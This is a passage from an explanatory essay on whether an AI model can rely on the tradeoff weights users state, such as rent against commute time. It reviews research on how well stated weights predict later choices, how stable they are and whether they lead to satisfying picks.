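These figures look much worse than 0.80, but they come from a harder test. Morris and colleagues compared the nine criteria within each person, so knowing which criteria matter to almost everyone was enough to raise the correlation. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one criterion at a time, testing, for example, whether those who said they cared more than others about the commute actually gave it more weight.

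Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, the correlation was only 0.59 to 0.65. The correlation of 0.5 for real people is therefore closer to the highest achievable score than it seems.

An assistant mainly needs weights that predict what the user will choose next. Participants in the first study repeated the task with new houses a day or two later, and Cash and Oppenheimer used the weights from each session to predict the choices in the other. Weights inferred from 14 choices predicted about 83% of choices correctly and stated weights about 81%, compared with a third for guessing. Asking directly was almost as good as observing 14 choices, much as written instructions came close to observed choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries. But observed choices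 also improved the predictions from stated weights, because the researchers used them to work out which levels of each criterion people preferred.

In both sets of experiments, people reported the weights behind choices they had just made. The user of an assistant has made no such choices and has to say how they want to choose in future. Morris and colleagues caution that their design can't show how well people would do this.

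Participants had also seen the range of each criterion many times while making the choices, which may be why simple questions about importance worked fairly well. Neither team changed the ranges to see whether people would adjust their answers, and Fischer's experiments suggest that many wouldn't have.

When stated and inferred weights disagree, the error may be in the choices. Huber's students overemphasized bad levels when choosing, even though they could see the right values on a chart. If a user says a minute is worth $9 but chooses as if it were worth $15, the assistant can't assume that $15 is what they really want.

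### When stated priorities fail to predict ratings

A study of AI responses seems to contradict these results. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important they found it for an AI's responses to be factual, safe, creative and so on. These people then held a few conversations and rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models.

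Chen and colleagues matched each of seven priorities to a feature they could measure in the text. For safety, they counted phrases expressing caution, and for factuality, numbers and capitalised words. They tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded the matching feature more. On average, raising the priority by one standard deviation increased the reward for a similar step in the feature by only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so there may have been no effect.

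Length had the largest effect of any feature, although the survey had no question about it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher.

The results changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' perceptions of how factual, safe or creative each model's responses were. People who gave an attribute a higher priority gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, ten times as large as for the text features. The effect disappeared (−0.06) when the researchers paired each priority with a different attribute, so these people weren't just rewarding models that were good at everything.

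The text features were apparently poor measures of what people had meant. For example, responses with more cautious phrases did not seem safer to readers. Part of the difference could also be statistical, because an average of many people's perceptions contains less noise than a count of phrases in one response.

Specific requests also predicted how much weight people gave to length in their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. The relative priorities from the survey did not predict this weight.

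Information about an individual did little to help predict which response that person would prefer. A model that knew nothing about the individual ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information, such as past requests, added only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11. People differed consistently in the weight they gave to length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate any one person's weights well.

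Both bodies of evidence can be right because the people were answering different questions. The housing experiments asked people about the same criteria they had just seen in a table. The participants who rated AI responses stated general priorities before seeing any responses, and the researchers had to guess which features of the text matched those priorities. The researchers also had much less behaviour from each person to check the answers against.

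Rent, commute and floor area are more like the criteria in the housing experiments, because the user and the assistant mean the same thing by a 20-minute commute. "A quiet street" is more like "safe" or "factual", because the assistant might measure it by distance from the main road while the user is thinking of barking dogs and the bar downstairs. The assistant could then recommend the wrong flat even if the stated weight is right.

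The assistant can avoid some of this by asking about things it can check, such as how much more rent the user would pay for a bedroom that doesn't face the road. It could also score quietness from what tenants say about each building. Those scores would be closer to the perception scores that worked for Chen and colleagues, but other people's scores can differ from the user's, as the MultiPref data showed.

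Timing is a harder problem, because an assistant has to ask about the weights before the user chooses, as in the AI study. It can reduce the problem by showing the user a few real flats first and by treating a request such as "something closer" as new evidence about the weights.

### Whether the weights hold when someone asks again

If a user gives different weights each time, the recommendation depends partly on when they were asked. In *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) had people weight the same criteria twice, either by rating each one separately or by dividing a fixed number of points among them. They then used both sets of weights to choose among simulated options. The same option won both times in 88% of cases with ratings, but in only 74% with points.

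People also liked rating better than dividing points. When an assistant has to ask directly, this is a reason to choose ratings over dividing points, but not over swing weighting or tradeoff questions, which Bottomley and colleagues did not include in this comparison.

Cash and Oppenheimer's participants also gave fairly stable answers. Over 24 to 48 hours, the average correlation between the first and second answers was 0.76 for percentages and 0.78 for importance ratings. The weights inferred from their choices were much less stable, at 0.47.

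To find out why, the researchers calculated which of the second day's houses each person would have picked by strictly following their first-day preferences. Weights inferred from those choices correlated at 0.75 with the original ones. The method could therefore recover fairly stable weights, and most of the remaining instability seems to have come from people choosing inconsistently.

This could mean that people's statements reflect their lasting preferences better than a few choices do. But some people may have remembered what they had said a day earlier. If they had constructed the preference while answering the first time, they could repeat the number even if it had little to do with how they choose.

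How stable the weights need to be depends on the options. If the flat-hunter later said $11 a minute and $10 a square metre instead of $9 and $8, Flat B's advantages would be worth $590 a month, and Flat A would still be the better choice by $10. At $12 and $11, those advantages would be worth $645, making Flat B the better choice.

There seem to be no field studies that ask people for the same numerical weights again after weeks or months. Such studies would be hard to interpret anyway, because people's preferences may really have changed by then. Cash and Oppenheimer kept the delay short partly for this reason, and partly because inconsistent people are more likely to drop out of a long study, which makes the remaining answers look too stable.

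The closest long-term evidence is about people's stated wishes rather than their weights. *PRISM-X* (2026) surveyed again 530 of the people whose ratings Chen and colleagues analysed. About 22 months earlier, these people had described in their own words how they wanted an AI to behave. When shown their description again, 92% agreed it still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, they changed an average of 57 characters, so agreement didn't always mean the old text was exactly right.

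A general wish such as "be honest and concise" can still hold after many changes in circumstances, but an exchange rate may not. A user who starts working from home three days a week makes far fewer trips, so a shorter commute should be worth much less to them each month. An assistant that remembers the $9 from last year should therefore ask for the amount again, and it should do so before showing the old figure because people easily agree with their own words. If the two amounts differ, the assistant can ask whether something has changed.

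### Whether people are glad of the choice later

There is very little evidence on whether weights lead people to options they are happy with later. The satisfaction experiments in earlier sections mostly asked people how they felt immediately after a recommendation, which can be misleading. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, people who had answered questions were more satisfied but also accepted more faulty recommendations.

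Cash and Oppenheimer came closer in their third study, in which 220 people chose between pop songs from descriptions alone. The descriptions covered six criteria, such as tempo, length and how easy the song was to dance to. The last of the 15 choices was between three real songs. After reporting their weights, participants listened to all three and rated their enjoyment of each from 0 to 100.

When people picked a song from its description, only 40% picked the one they later enjoyed most, compared with the third expected by chance. The others enjoyed their pick 27 points less than their favourite, on average.

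People whose stated weights were closer to their inferred weights were not significantly more likely to have picked their favourite, but when they picked wrongly, they tended to lose less enjoyment. Among people who picked wrongly, the correlation between the mismatch in their weights and the enjoyment they lost was 0.22, so the mismatch accounted for only about 5% of the variation in lost enjoyment. Cash and Oppenheimer had not planned to look only at this group, but the correlation was similar, at 0.19, when they included everyone. They call this suggestive evidence and recommend repeating the study.

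Even a stronger correlation would not show that asking for weights helps. Nobody in the study received a song chosen by their stated weights, and people who know themselves well may choose better for other reasons. The low success rate also suggests that the six criteria missed much of what makes a song enjoyable. Someone choosing a flat by rent, commute and floor area could likewise end up with thin walls or a dark kitchen, however carefully they weighted those three criteria.

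A direct test would randomly assign some users to an assistant that asks for tradeoffs and others to one that guesses them. After both groups had spent several months in their new homes, researchers would ask whether they would now pay $90 a month to make their commute ten minutes shorter. Asking only whether they were happy with their flat would not be enough, because people get used to where they live and never find out what the other flat was like. If many people who had said $9 a minute now said $15, they had originally misjudged the commute. If they still said $9 but wanted to move because of the noise, the weights were fine and the list of criteria was incomplete.
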